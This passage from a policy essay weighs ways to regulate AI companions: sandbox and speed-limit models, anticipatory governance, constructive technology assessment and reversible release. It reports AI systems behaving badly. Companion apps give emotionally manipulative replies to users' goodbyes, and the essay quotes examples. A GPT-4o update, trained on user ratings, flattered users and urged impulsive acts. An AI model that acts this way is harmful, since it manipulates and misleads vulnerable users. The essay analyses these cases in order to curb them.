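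The case for the sandbox has two weak points. Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs, so their model can't show when a regulator is too fearful. If the developer is right that a chatbot is safe, the sandbox only delays a useful product. They also assume that a trial produces public information that both sides trust. Robert Kehoe's studies of lead show that this assumption can fail badly when the seller runs the research.

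Their treatment of irreversible release is also too simple for chatbots. They represent it by giving the second period no weight, which removes any reason to run a trial. In Gans's model, the planner can still protect people who haven't started using the product. This is closer to the case of AI companions, because a company can close one to new users even if existing users can't bear to leave.

### A speed limit

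A two-stage sandbox gives the regulator only one chance to use what it has learned, but evidence about chatbots keeps arriving. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model many decisions, with people learning both by doing, as more of the technology comes into use, and by waiting, as time passes at a fixed scale of use. Learning by doing is risky because the technology can't be scaled back, but waiting delays its benefits.

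Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a company may expand the technology in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose if it controlled the technology and knew only what it knows now. A company that stays within the cap pays no tax or penalty.

Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the company gains more than society does if the technology succeeds, or suffers less if it fails. With the same information, the company would then be at least as keen to expand as the regulator. If it holds back, it has probably seen something that would make the regulator hold back too, so the regulator can safely leave it alone below the limit. Whatever the company privately learns, the limit guarantees society at least as good an expected result as the regulator could achieve by running the technology itself.

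A tax can't give the same guarantee. In an earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) describe a danger they call weak optimism. A company expands, nothing terrible happens, and it becomes slightly more confident, just enough to make the next expansion profitable after tax but not enough to make it a good risk for society. This can repeat until disaster strikes. A fixed quota stops this cycle because the company can't expand past it, however confident it becomes.

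Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, of the policies with this guarantee, only the speed limit would never give a regulator a reason to abandon it. A regulator might threaten a heavy tax and then drop it once the product was in use, and a company that expected this would ignore the threat. The speed limit avoids this problem because the regulator would choose it anyway at every stage. But the proof leaves out politics. A regulator may abandon a limit it still believes in under pressure from thousands of users who want their companions improved, or from a company with billions invested in them.

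A slow release also gives people time to reduce the harm. Companies can improve how a chatbot responds to a suicidal user, for instance, and schools can learn what to watch for. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds if harms become harder to fix as the technology spreads.

The guarantee concerns the worst case, so a speed limit may do worse on average than a policy designed for the way companies learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm. That inference is reasonable for sudden disasters but much weaker for harms that would not have had time to appear.

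### Harms that need many users and many years

Suppose a companion does serious harm to 1 in 1,000 of its users, but only after five years of use. Laboratory tests without users would never find this harm. A five-year trial of 2,000 people would produce about two cases, which researchers could easily put down to chance. If 100,000 people started using the companion at once, there would be about 100 cases, and if 800 million did, there would be about 800,000. Both releases would reveal the harm after five years, so the larger one would do far more damage without revealing it any sooner.

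Neither of the simpler models handles delayed harm well. In Acemoglu and Lensman's equation, each year without visible harm lowers the estimated danger. A regulator that began with an estimate of 20% would lower it to about 16% after five such years, despite having learned nothing about a harm that takes five years to appear. In Gans's model, a full release always reveals the harm before the planner's next decision. If the harm appears later than that, the planner has no reason to release early in order to learn, and should release the chatbot only when p is below 0.25, the same threshold as without learning.

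Gans's reversible case also assumes that the damage ends when the planner withdraws the product. That may be true of a chatbot that wastes people's evenings. But withdrawing an AI companion can't give a 20-year-old back the years in which their friends were learning to make up after arguments. Similarly, children who had breathed lead from petrol did not regain their lost IQ points when governments removed it.

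In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, some facts about a technology, such as slow side effects, can become visible only after it has reached a certain scale and enough time has passed. For harms of this kind, a sensible speed limit would depend on how long existing users had been exposed. A company with a million users who had all joined last month would have little evidence to justify expanding further.

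A rough calculation shows when waiting for such evidence is worth the cost. Suppose that a year with the companion is worth $50 to the average user, and that the regulator sees a 20% chance that five years of use harms 1 user in 1,000. Delaying a wide release for five years would cost each would-be user $250 in lost benefits and spare them a 1 in 5,000 chance of harm. The delay is worthwhile only if one case of harm is at least as bad as losing $1.25 million. Death would be that bad, but a few lonely years might not be. If the harm would instead affect 1 user in 20, the threshold falls to $25,000, and a lasting difficulty in forming friendships could easily be that bad. The case for a slow release is therefore stronger for common, lasting harms to teenagers than for rare harms to adults, unless the rare ones are fatal.

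Some harms, such as a change in what teenagers expect of a friend, emerge only over years and across whole communities. To detect them, regulators would have to compare schools or towns, as Braghieri, Levy and Makarin did with colleges. Limiting the speed of release could make such comparisons possible if a product reached some places years before others.

All four models also assume that there is one fact to discover, whether the technology is harmful. But chatbots change so quickly that a finding about one version may not apply to the next. Evidence about features that persist across versions, such as memory, constant availability and displays of affection, would stay useful for longer. A regulator could limit those features instead of particular versions, though it would have to decide how much of the earlier evidence still applies to each new version.

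A speed limit also works only on releases that regulators can still control. It can't bind private copies of an open-weight model, and it comes too late for the hundreds of millions of people who already use general assistants. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that a technology never shrinks, so in their model the limit applies only to further growth. For chatbots, it would apply to products most people don't have yet, such as a companion that remembers years of conversation or one designed for young children.

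## Can harms be anticipated before there is evidence of them?

A regulator who limits the speed of a release still has to decide which harms to look for. Some useful guesses about emotionally engaging AI came long before today's products. Joseph Weizenbaum warned in 1976 against handing human care over to machines that could not understand people, and Sherry Turkle warned in 2011 that people might come to prefer such machines to one another. These warnings suggest that careful observers can identify a kind of harm decades early, but cannot predict how common or how bad it will be. The hardest harms to anticipate are those that change the standards people will later use to judge the technology.

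### Preparing without predicting

Anticipatory governance means building a society's ability to explore how a technology might develop, and to act on those possibilities before the technology's effects are certain. Researchers at Arizona State University developed it in the 2000s for nanotechnology, which builds materials and devices at the scale of molecules. A 2003 American law had called for nanotechnology research to consider its effects on society, although few of the revolutionary products researchers promised existed yet.

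Guston (2010), in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, distinguishes anticipation from prediction and connects it with "capacity", the ability to deal with something when it comes. A hospital, for example, can train its staff to treat fifty injured people at once without predicting whether a train crash or a fire will injure them. Guston also wants governments to consider options besides allowing or banning a technology, such as licences, liability, technical standards and codes of conduct.

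The method combines foresight, engagement and integration. Foresight means describing several plausible futures for people to discuss. Engagement brings the public together with researchers. The Arizona group did this in 2008, when citizens in six parts of the United States debated the use of nanotechnology to enhance human abilities. Integration has social scientists work alongside scientists and engineers. In one project, ten doctoral students carried out twenty studies using this approach in laboratories in North America, Western Europe and East Asia.

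Barben, Fisher and colleagues (2008), in *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology*, argued that these activities depend on one another. Citizens need scenarios to discuss, and scientists can't take account of public values until somebody has asked the public about them.

### How a scenario exercise runs

*Negotiating Plausibility* (Selin, 2014) describes an exercise called NanoFutures. The Arizona researchers began by writing ten short descriptions of imaginary products in the style of technical sales literature, drawing on scientific papers, popular science and science fiction. One product was a drug that would lie inactive in a prisoner's body until the prisoner crossed a boundary and a radio signal released it. The researchers left out the social consequences so that participants would raise their own concerns.

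They then asked scientists whether each product could work. An engineer rejected a tattoo whose magnetic ink would shift into new patterns, because the magnets would pull the ink out of the skin. He proposed a removable tattoo instead. The scientists also worked backwards from each product, listing the discoveries it would need and estimating when they might come. In May 2008 the researchers put the descriptions on a website and invited scientists, campaigners, policy specialists and members of the public to debate them.

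An exercise like this produces questions and arguments, but no probabilities. Selin acknowledges that the researchers steer the debate by choosing which products to describe, and that talk of the distant future can distract people from present problems. Recruiting was also difficult, and most of the scientists who took part already knew the group or had experience of science policy.

Technical checks took up much of NanoFutures, but they would add little to a similar exercise for chatbots. Suppose the imaginary product is a companion that a child receives at six and that remembers every conversation until the child is eighteen. Engineers could quickly say that it is feasible, but how the child would behave is uncertain. The organisers would therefore need developmental psychologists, teachers and teenagers. The most useful result might be a list of things to measure, such as whether children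 tell the companion about a quarrel before they tell anyone else.

### Official practice

Governments have endorsed the idea, at least in published guidance. The OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) asks the organisation's member countries, most of them rich democracies, to agree on guiding values, gather intelligence about new technologies, involve the public, write rules they can adapt, and cooperate internationally. It advises officials to gather intelligence by scanning for early signs of important technologies, judging how much concern each one deserves and whether it is ready for government action, and then assessing its risks and possible futures with a wider group.

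Science ministers welcomed the framework in 2024. It has since shaped a toolkit for technologies that read or influence the brain, according to the OECD's *Anticipatory governance of emerging technologies*. The OECD has also developed a tool with the World Health Organization for assessing new health technologies. The OECD's *Steering AI's future* applies the framework to AI.

The framework's published highlights acknowledge that generative AI took many people by surprise. They don't specify how strong an early sign must be before a government should act, the question Touart and Kehoe disagreed about in 1925. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026), a guide based on 129 exercises, lists interpreting early signals among the remaining difficulties.

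There is little evidence that anticipatory exercises change decisions. Guston reports that one research group changed its focus after a workshop on its device for detecting disease before symptoms appear, and that scientists in the laboratory studies changed some of their practices. But the organisers were judging their own work, and researchers often change direction without a workshop. The decisions also concerned experiments, which are easier to influence than a company's decision to sell a product. Genus and Stirling cite critics who find that public engagement has stayed marginal because officials and companies make their main commitments elsewhere. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) claims only that the approach can help but may not be a complete solution.

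### Two early warnings

Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published a program called ELIZA in 1966. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist by picking out words the user had typed and turning them into questions, without understanding them. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet she asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. Also in 1966, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues suggested that a computer could treat several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum was appalled, and in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that computers should not take over work that calls for respect, understanding and love, even if they could imitate it well.

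Turkle, also at MIT, spent years interviewing children and older people about robot toys and pets. In *Alone Together* (2011) she warned that people would accept robots first as better than nothing and later as better than other people, because a robot offers company without the demands of friendship. One 15-year-old told her that a robot would understand school life better than his father did, because it would have a larger database.

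Both were right that people would grow attached to software while knowing it was software. Weizenbaum was also right that attachment forms quickly, as the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues showed.

Turkle's further claim, that people would come to prefer machines to one another, has less support. Nearly all the young people in Gallup's survey had a strong in-person friendship, and the Replika trial found no significant effect on people's relationships. Some users do put a chatbot first, such as the woman who considered herself married to hers. But Turkle predicted a slow change, which neither a single survey nor a three-week trial could detect, so her prediction remains open. No study can settle Weizenbaum's main claim, which was a moral objection to computer therapists even if they worked.

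Hindsight makes both warnings look more useful than they were. People remember them because chatbots became popular, and forget worries that faded, such as the 1990s concern about children grieving for Tamagotchis, digital pets that died if neglected. A government could not have worked out from either book in 2011 which product to restrict. But either book might have justified a smaller step, such as starting regular surveys of how teenagers make and keep friends before AI companions spread.

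### From product traits to harms

In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, published in November 2025, W. Bradley Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and eight colleagues looked for risky product traits in real incidents, expert discussions and science fiction, and kept any they found plausibly harmful. They then linked each trait to possible causes, such as commercial incentives, and to possible harms, from lost autonomy to death. They examined four traits in detail and fourteen others more briefly.

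One of the four traits is "high attachment anxiety", in which a companion acts hurt when the user leaves or jealous when the user mentions a friend. The cause might be training text full of jealous lovers, or a company that rewards its system for long conversations. The user might then see friends less often to avoid upsetting the companion. Knox and his colleagues compare this with a better design, in which the companion tells the user to enjoy the evening. They present every causal link as a hypothesis for others to test. A researcher could, for instance, randomly assign people to one version or the other and count the evenings they spend with friends.

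Their evidence is stronger for some traits than for others. For attachment anxiety, they cite an analysis in which AI companions commonly responded to a goodbye by guilt-tripping the user or using other manipulation. For relationships that never reach a natural end, they rely largely on Replika users who described feeling guilty about leaving. They also list a product's vulnerability to being withdrawn, but this was partly hindsight because OpenAI had already removed GPT-4o once. The second removal, in February 2026, came after they had published and brought more of the grief they had described.

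The most original idea in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, by Knox and his colleagues, is the "empathic shutdown problem", which is that people who care about an AI might be unwilling to switch it off, even if they believed it was dangerous. AI safety researchers have long asked whether a dangerous AI would let people switch it off. The #keep4o campaign is a weak early example of the empathic shutdown problem. In Keeman and Keeman's tests, the model its supporters defended was worse than a newer one at noticing a child's self-harm. But few of them seem to have thought it dangerous, and OpenAI retired it anyway.

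A list this long is hard to prove wrong as a whole. It includes harm from companions that never leave and from companions that vanish, and the possibility that companions will make people more alike or more eccentric. Different users could suffer each of these, but almost any outcome would then seem to confirm the list. Regulators should therefore give weight to individual links that researchers have tested, and treat the rest as suggestions for research.

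Knox and his colleagues say that a companion does harm if people end up worse off than they would be either without it or with a more responsibly designed one. Suppose a lonely man's well-being is 6 out of 10 with his current companion, but would be 5 without one and 7 with a better design. By this definition, his companion harms him. Comparing it with a better design makes sense for a regulator writing design rules, but would mislead one considering a ban, because a ban would reduce his well-being to 5.

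### The case against speculation

In a 2007 essay on nanotechnology, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticized speculative ethics for beginning with an "if" and then proceeding as though the "if" had come true. For example, someone might argue that if AI companions become better listeners than people, teenagers will stop confiding in their friends and will then grow up unable to form friendships. Each of these three steps sounds plausible, but if each has only an even chance given those before it, the chance that all three happen is one in eight.

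In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, Nordmann later accepted anticipation that prepares people for the world as it is. Learner drivers watch for a child running after a ball, and pilots practise for engine failure, because such things have happened before. He rejected attempts to anticipate a future transformed by a new technology, arguing that its people will have changed too, so nobody today can judge it as they will. Imagining such futures can also distract experts from present developments. His example is fracking, an old idea that surprised energy planners who were watching the newest inventions.

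Nordmann would still let people imagine other worlds, as long as they treat them as proposals to judge and not as forecasts. Guston replied, in a passage Nordmann quotes, that an "ethical ostrich" who looks only at the present may help perpetuate existing injustices. The philosopher Rebecca Roache argued that ethicists already speculate whenever they use thought experiments. Nordmann answers that people who use a thought experiment don't pretend that its premise will come true.

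Nordmann is right about the "if", but an unlikely harm can still deserve attention. A one in eight chance of lasting damage to many teenagers would justify monitoring, though perhaps not a ban. His distinction also helps sort the harmful traits. A companion that begs its user to stay is like the child running after the ball, because it has happened and a company can prepare for it. A society in which most people find human friends second-rate is the kind of future he thinks nobody can assess in advance.

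Collingridge's doubts were more practical, since he expected forecasts to be wrong. Genus and Stirling explain that he wanted decision makers to learn from similar past decisions and to examine a technology's present qualities, such as its flexibility. For AI companions, the changes to Replika in 2023 and ChatGPT in 2025 already show that sudden withdrawal hurts people, so nobody needs a scenario to predict that harm. Collingridge also described a hedging circle, in which a forecast can help to bring about what it describes. If councils close social clubs because they expect lonely people to use chatbots instead, more lonely people will turn to chatbots.

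Selin accepts that imagined futures influence real ones, and NanoFutures was meant to have that effect. Using several scenarios reduces the danger of this influence, since no single one becomes the official forecast. It also lets anticipation serve Collingridge's purpose, because a regulator can ask of each scenario how people would discover that a decision was mistaken and how hard it would be to correct, without knowing which scenario is most likely.

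### Changing what people want from a friend

The Dutch philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra studies how technologies alter morals, which he calls techno-moral change. The contraceptive pill, for example, helped change what many people thought about sex outside marriage. In 2010 Marianne Boenink, Swierstra and Dirk Stemerding proposed a way to write scenarios that include such changes. The writers describe current moral views, imagine the disputes a new technology would start, and work out how people might settle them.

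Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek (2019) thought such scenarios were too speculative to rely on. They studied online discussions of Google Glass, glasses with a camera and a small display, and found people working out new meanings of privacy in response. From this they drew a second version of the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, nobody knows how a technology will change the values by which people judge it, and by the time people know, the technology is hard to change. They recommend watching the change as it starts. Their evidence shows people rethinking privacy, but it doesn't show a lasting shift. Google stopped selling the glasses to consumers in 2015.

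The problem is acute for AI companions because they may change what people expect of friendship, and those expectations affect the evidence of harm. Psychologists often define loneliness as the gap between the relationships a person has and the ones they want. By this definition, a man who sees his friends once a month but would like to see them every week is lonely. If he still sees them once a month after five years with a companion, but no longer wants more, a questionnaire will record an improvement whether he is content or has given up on his friends.

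Some traits described in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* could shift expectations in this way. If users can reset a companion to its state before a quarrel, they may come to find a friend's lasting anger unreasonable. Kirk and colleagues saw people's beliefs about AI shift within a month. Those participants were adults who knew friendship before chatbots, whereas a child who has had an AI companion since the age of six may have no earlier experience of friendship to compare it with.

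Researchers can partly separate a change in people's lives from a change in their standards. They can ask about facts, such as how many people would drive the respondent to hospital at night. They can also use anchoring vignettes, a survey method that the political scientist Gary King and his colleagues introduced in 2004, in which everyone rates the same fictional case. If teenagers in 2027 say that a girl whose friend cancels plans once a month has a good friendship, and teenagers in 2037 call the same friendship poor, standards have risen. Researchers would need to ask the question in 2027, though, because by 2037 they may have trouble finding teenagers whose idea of friendship hasn't been influenced by chatbots. Robert Kehoe had a similar problem in studying lead, because he had no lead-free people to compare with his exposed workers.

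A change in values need not be a harm, even if it can be measured well. Many people think the pill changed sexual morals for the better, and people in 2040 may be glad to expect more of software and less of their friends. Nordmann considers it paternalistic to judge their lives by today's values. His objection is weaker for AI companions than for distant technologies, because many of the people concerned are already at school, and the companies that would shape their values earn money from their attachment.

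A regulator can't settle this by choosing today's values or tomorrow's, but some outcomes would count as harms by either standard, such as a suicide or a habit that the user wants to break and can't. A regulator can act on those without deciding what friendship ought to be.

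## Can a product be steered while it is being designed?

Foresight exercises can identify a possible harm, but they don't change the product. Constructive technology assessment (CTA) brings users, critics and regulators into the design of a technology. It has worked best where the makers had their own reasons to listen. It will probably work less well where a company gains from the feature that others object to, as with AI companions that press users to stay after they say goodbye.

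### Dutch origins

Technology assessment is the study of a technology's likely effects. Until 1984, experts mostly wrote these studies for politicians, after engineers had settled the design. That year the Dutch government called for assessments that would help people work out what they needed from a technology and would influence decisions during its development. In 1986 it founded the Netherlands Organisation for Technology Assessment, which helped academics develop constructive technology assessment (CTA). *Managing technology in society* (Rip, Misa and Schot, 1995) collects papers on CTA from a workshop at the University of Twente.

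They objected to a division of labour in which companies and laboratories develop a technology and governments deal with its effects afterwards. Designers make assumptions about society whether or not they mean to. Johan Schot, a historian of technology, calls these assumptions "scripts" in his encyclopedia entry *Constructive Technology Assessment*. For example, the designer of a ticket machine that takes only bank cards assumes that every passenger has one. A few passengers without cards could point out the mistake before anyone builds the machine.

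In *Towards New Forms of Participatory Technology Development*, Schot (2001) also wants participants to question their own aims. A carmaker that asks customers about comfort and speed will learn that they want more of both, but not whether they would rather travel some other way.

### Three ways to influence a design

Schot and Rip (1997), in *The past and future of constructive technology assessment*, name three strategies: technology forcing, protected niches for experiment, and organised contact between developers and other groups.

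In technology forcing, a government sets a requirement that existing products can't meet and leaves the makers to find a way. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required a cut of about 90% in carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel from new cars by 1975. Carmakers said they couldn't meet the deadline, but they fitted catalytic converters to most of their 1975 models. The government postponed the full limits until the early 1980s. Schot complains that catalytic converters have "barely made a dent" in pollution. This understates their effect on the gases they remove, though they don't reduce how much fuel people burn.

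A niche protects a new technology from ordinary competition while its makers and users learn. Danish wind power developed in what would now be called a niche. From 1979 the government paid 30% of the cost of a turbine if a national test station had approved the design. Owners published their machines' output and breakdowns, so builders could learn from one another's faults. Danish firms gradually enlarged their small turbines and were exporting thousands to California by the mid-1980s. West Germany went straight to a giant turbine, Growian, which ran for only about 420 hours. Sørensen, who has studied how wind turbines and electric cars became mainstream, asks what happened to the local control that their early supporters valued.

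Dutch researchers tried organised contact in a government programme on sustainable technology that began in 1993. One project asked whether new protein foods could replace meat. Scientists, food companies, supermarkets, ministries, and consumer and environmental groups met three times. They agreed on minimum standards for a substitute and found that the developers had neglected taste and texture. Several of the companies and universities then started new research. Schot considers this a success, but notes that the participants never discussed what people value in food, and that the wider group had no part in the later research.

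### A social scientist in the laboratory

After such meetings, researchers go back to the laboratory and make hundreds of smaller decisions on their own. In *Midstream Modulation of Technology*, Fisher, Mahajan and Mitcham proposed a way to influence those decisions. They compared a technology's development to a river and focused on the midstream stage, where scientists and engineers decide how to do the work. Upstream, officials decide which research to fund, often before they can know its effects. Downstream, regulators and customers respond to the finished product, when it is often too late to change it.

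In midstream modulation, a social scientist or humanities scholar joins a laboratory and regularly discusses the researchers' decisions with them. For each decision, they discuss the opportunity, considerations, alternatives and likely outcomes. Erik Fisher first tried this in a university engineering laboratory, where one researcher changed several decisions as a result.

*Midstream Modulation in Biotechnology Industry* (Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer, 2012) describes a test of the method at DSM, a Dutch company. Steven Flipse interviewed five researchers about once a week, twelve times each, while they were developing a microbe to make a product that usually comes from oil. At first, the lead geneticist could not name any ethical or social issue in his work. By the end, he mentioned genetic modification and sustainability without help.

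The geneticist also wanted to present his results at a conference, but the business department had refused. He later argued that a talk would show the market how much greener DSM's process was, and managers agreed. Flipse had raised the matter with executives too, so the new argument may not have been the only reason.

Before the interviews, four of the five researchers saw such discussions as an extra task; afterwards, all five saw them as part of the job. This is weak evidence that midstream modulation changes technology. DSM chose the participants, there was no comparison group, and anyone who discusses ethics every week for three months will have more to say about it. Flipse and colleagues describe changes in what the researchers noticed and how they argued, not in the product. The geneticist, for example, came to see sustainability as a way to win an argument with the business department.

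### What companions say when users leave

How a companion replies to a goodbye is a small decision that a team might make without much thought. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, audited these replies on six popular apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then send a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times on each app, and two of them judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

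The share of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4%. There were none on Flourish, a wellness app, so a companion app can work without them. The most common kind of manipulative reply suggested that the user was leaving too soon.

The audit doesn't show that companies planned these replies. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI offer huge numbers of characters, many of them written by users, and a jealous reply may simply follow from the character's description. The pattern could also have come from a model's training, as Knox and his colleagues suggested.

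To test whether the replies work, the researchers asked 1,161 American adults to talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave a randomly chosen reply, and people could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
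|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let them go | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user and begs them to stay | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

De Freitas and colleagues report that manipulation raised engagement by up to 14 times. The multiple is large because people who received a neutral farewell sent almost no further messages. The most effective reply kept people for an extra 82 seconds. Even if it worked once a day and never wore off, it would take about eight hours a year from each user.

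People stayed because they were curious or annoyed, not because they expected to enjoy the conversation more, and that is more worrying than the time they lost. Among 250 people who sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite about it. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of "one more thing" worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

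That reply also did not make people more likely to say they would quit. A company that tracked only usage and cancellations would conclude that it had improved its product. The experiments involved adults who were new to the chatbot, so the effect on teenagers or on people attached to an AI companion is unknown.

### Designing a better goodbye

Suppose a company is building an AI companion and hasn't decided how it should respond when a user says goodbye. Participants in a CTA process could begin by writing down the assumption behind each option. Designers might choose "I'll miss you" because they assume users like to feel missed, or "One more thing" because they assume a longer conversation is better.

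The company would then bring in people who see the problem differently. It would need the employee who sets the targets for time spent in the app, because that person can overrule a designer. It should also invite people who have given up a companion, people who love theirs, teenagers, parents, a consumer regulator and a clinician who works on suicide prevention. Schot recommends that neither the developers nor their critics run the discussion.

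Clinicians, parents and people who enjoy role-play might each notice something that a designer would miss. A clinician could explain that a goodbye is sometimes a sign that someone is suicidal, so a companion that always let people go without a word would be dangerous. A parent might think of a child who is still chatting an hour past bedtime. Someone who enjoys role-play might want a dramatic character to protest when they leave, and would find a standard farewell dull.

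Next, the company could randomly assign volunteers to different replies. It would record how long they took to leave and ask whether they had felt free to go and, the next day, whether they were glad they had stayed. If answers on a 100-point scale varied about as much as they did in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, 140 people per reply would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. That is a small trial for a company with millions of users, but the company would still need to test after launch to see how people respond once they are attached.

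Before launch, the company could instruct the companion not to ask a question or raise a new subject after a goodbye, unless the user seems to be in danger. It could let adults choose a clingier character. In training, it could stop rewarding the model for messages that users send after trying to leave, and drop those messages from the metrics it uses to judge managers. The group might also ask whether a product for lonely people should aim for long conversations at all, the kind of question that never came up in the meetings about meat substitutes.

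### What AI companies have tried

AI companies have adopted parts of this approach. OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour require ChatGPT to respect users' relationships with other people, and the company has begun to treat emotional reliance on the chatbot as a safety problem. Fraser and colleagues consider this the most sophisticated attempt so far to deal with risks from a user's relationship with a chatbot, rather than from particular harmful messages. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that people should come back to Claude because it helps them, not out of compulsion.

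OpenAI has also asked for advice. In October 2025 it announced that more than 170 mental health clinicians had helped it by writing model answers and grading ChatGPT's replies. It estimated that the resulting update cut unsatisfactory replies to emotionally reliant users by about 80%. Earlier that year, it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible replies to contentious questions, and it changed some of its rules in response.

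The work with clinicians resembles CTA in that outsiders helped to define a good reply, and OpenAI measured the result and changed the product. But it came more than a year after GPT-4o launched, and OpenAI chose the advisers and was free to ignore them. Fraser and colleagues criticise OpenAI's approach as unenforceable and hard for outsiders to check. They add that companion providers have not properly involved users in major changes. If OpenAI had discussed removing GPT-4o with a few dozen devoted users before August 2025, it could have learned with little effort how much some of them would grieve.

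Consultations outside the companies have the opposite weakness. *AI Companions* (Polgar, Ferentinos and colleagues, 2026) reports one by All Tech Is Human, an American non-profit. No company had to respond to the consultation, which drew on more than 25 experts and an informal survey with 108 responses. In the survey, 73% of respondents were worried about over-dependence, and only 14% expected companions to do more good than harm over the next ten years. About half of the respondents worked in universities, the technology industry or civil society, so the survey is weak evidence of what ordinary users think.

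Fraser and colleagues prefer the way Australia wrote its online safety code. Industry drafted the code, and a regulator approved it and can enforce it. This arrangement gives both sides a reason to keep talking, though the regulator may grow too close to the companies. The code also focuses more on harmful content than on relationships with chatbots.

### Who decides in the end

The main objection to CTA is that it leaves power with the developer and reaches citizens last. Schot's own cases support this. In most of the Dutch sustainability projects, users and citizens took no part, partly because the managers needed to attract businesses, their only source of lasting funds. In 1996 the Dutch government announced a year of public debate on whether Rotterdam needed a larger harbour. Many senior officials and industry representatives withheld their comments until the debate was over. The government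 decided to build, and 71% of the participants surveyed said citizens had little influence. Genus and Stirling cite a related concern, that consultation by invitation can reinforce a decision instead of opening it to challenge.

Schot replies that participation can improve a decision without handing it over to the participants. The Rotterdam plan included studies of whether some polluting activities could leave the harbour, and he believes the studies would never have happened without the debate. The consumer and environmental groups in the protein project also felt better prepared for later arguments about biotechnology. Fisher and colleagues add that the public can't be present for every decision in a laboratory, so the people who are there need to learn to think more broadly. They want this to supplement regulation and public debate.

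This is a good reply when the developer and the public want roughly the same thing. People don't buy meat substitutes that taste bad, so food companies had good reason to listen. But the promise of "one more thing" kept people talking without making them want to quit the app, so a company could discuss it thoroughly with the public and still leave it in.

In such a case, regulators probably need to combine consultation with some technology forcing. A regulator could require that companions almost never manipulate a user who is trying to leave, and let each company work out how. It could check compliance fairly easily by repeating the audit. If 300 test conversations produced no manipulative replies, the regulator could be 95% confident that the true rate in such conversations was below about 1%.

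## How can emotionally engaging AI be released so that the decision can be reversed?

Consultation and audits can catch some faults in a chatbot before launch, but others appear only once people use it. Reversible deployment means releasing a product so that its maker can limit, alter or withdraw it, with consequences that are known and accepted in advance. A chatbot's maker can usually restore the old software within a day or two, but it can't undo users' attachment to the new version. It therefore needs to find the faults before many people become attached.

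### Five days in April

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive acts, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

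OpenAI therefore needed about three days to detect the error and two to correct it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so the update could reach a great many people in that time.

OpenAI had tested the update before launch, and its automated evaluations looked good. Users also liked the update in an A/B test, in which a company gives a new version to a small number of users and compares them with the rest. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but no test required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and launched the update. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the update's behaviour clearly went against OpenAI's published rules for its models.

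The users' approval was weaker evidence in the update's favor than it seemed. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, and it believes this extra signal weakened the main one, which had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test then judged the model partly by the same kind of rating. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on such a test even if it has other faults.

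Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat a model's personality as a possible reason to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce small updates as well as large ones. The promise about blocking launches matters most, because in April the company released the model despite a warning.

This reversal was easy for reasons that won't always hold. The old version was still available, users could see the fault in a single reply, and they had had the new personality for five days at most. A rollback also doesn't fix faults that the old version shares. If each of ten updates made a chatbot 0.2 points warmer on a ten-point scale, no single update would look alarming compared with the last, but together they would add two points. Such drift is plausible, because Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking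 in new models had been rising by almost a point a year.

### Limiting a release

In a staged release, a company gives a feature to, say, 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, checking the results at each step. It can still decide to withhold the feature from users who don't have it yet. But early users may already be attached, since attachment can form within weeks. The company also has to wait long enough between steps to learn from the results. OpenAI's update passed its small test and went to everyone else within two days.

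Caps limit either the number of users or the time each one spends. A cap on users limits how many people could be hurt if the product is withdrawn, and economists have argued for it on theoretical grounds. A cap on hours can still leave considerable room for attachment. A limit of two hours a day, which several companies might consider strict, would allow at least twelve times the daily use that produced attachment in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

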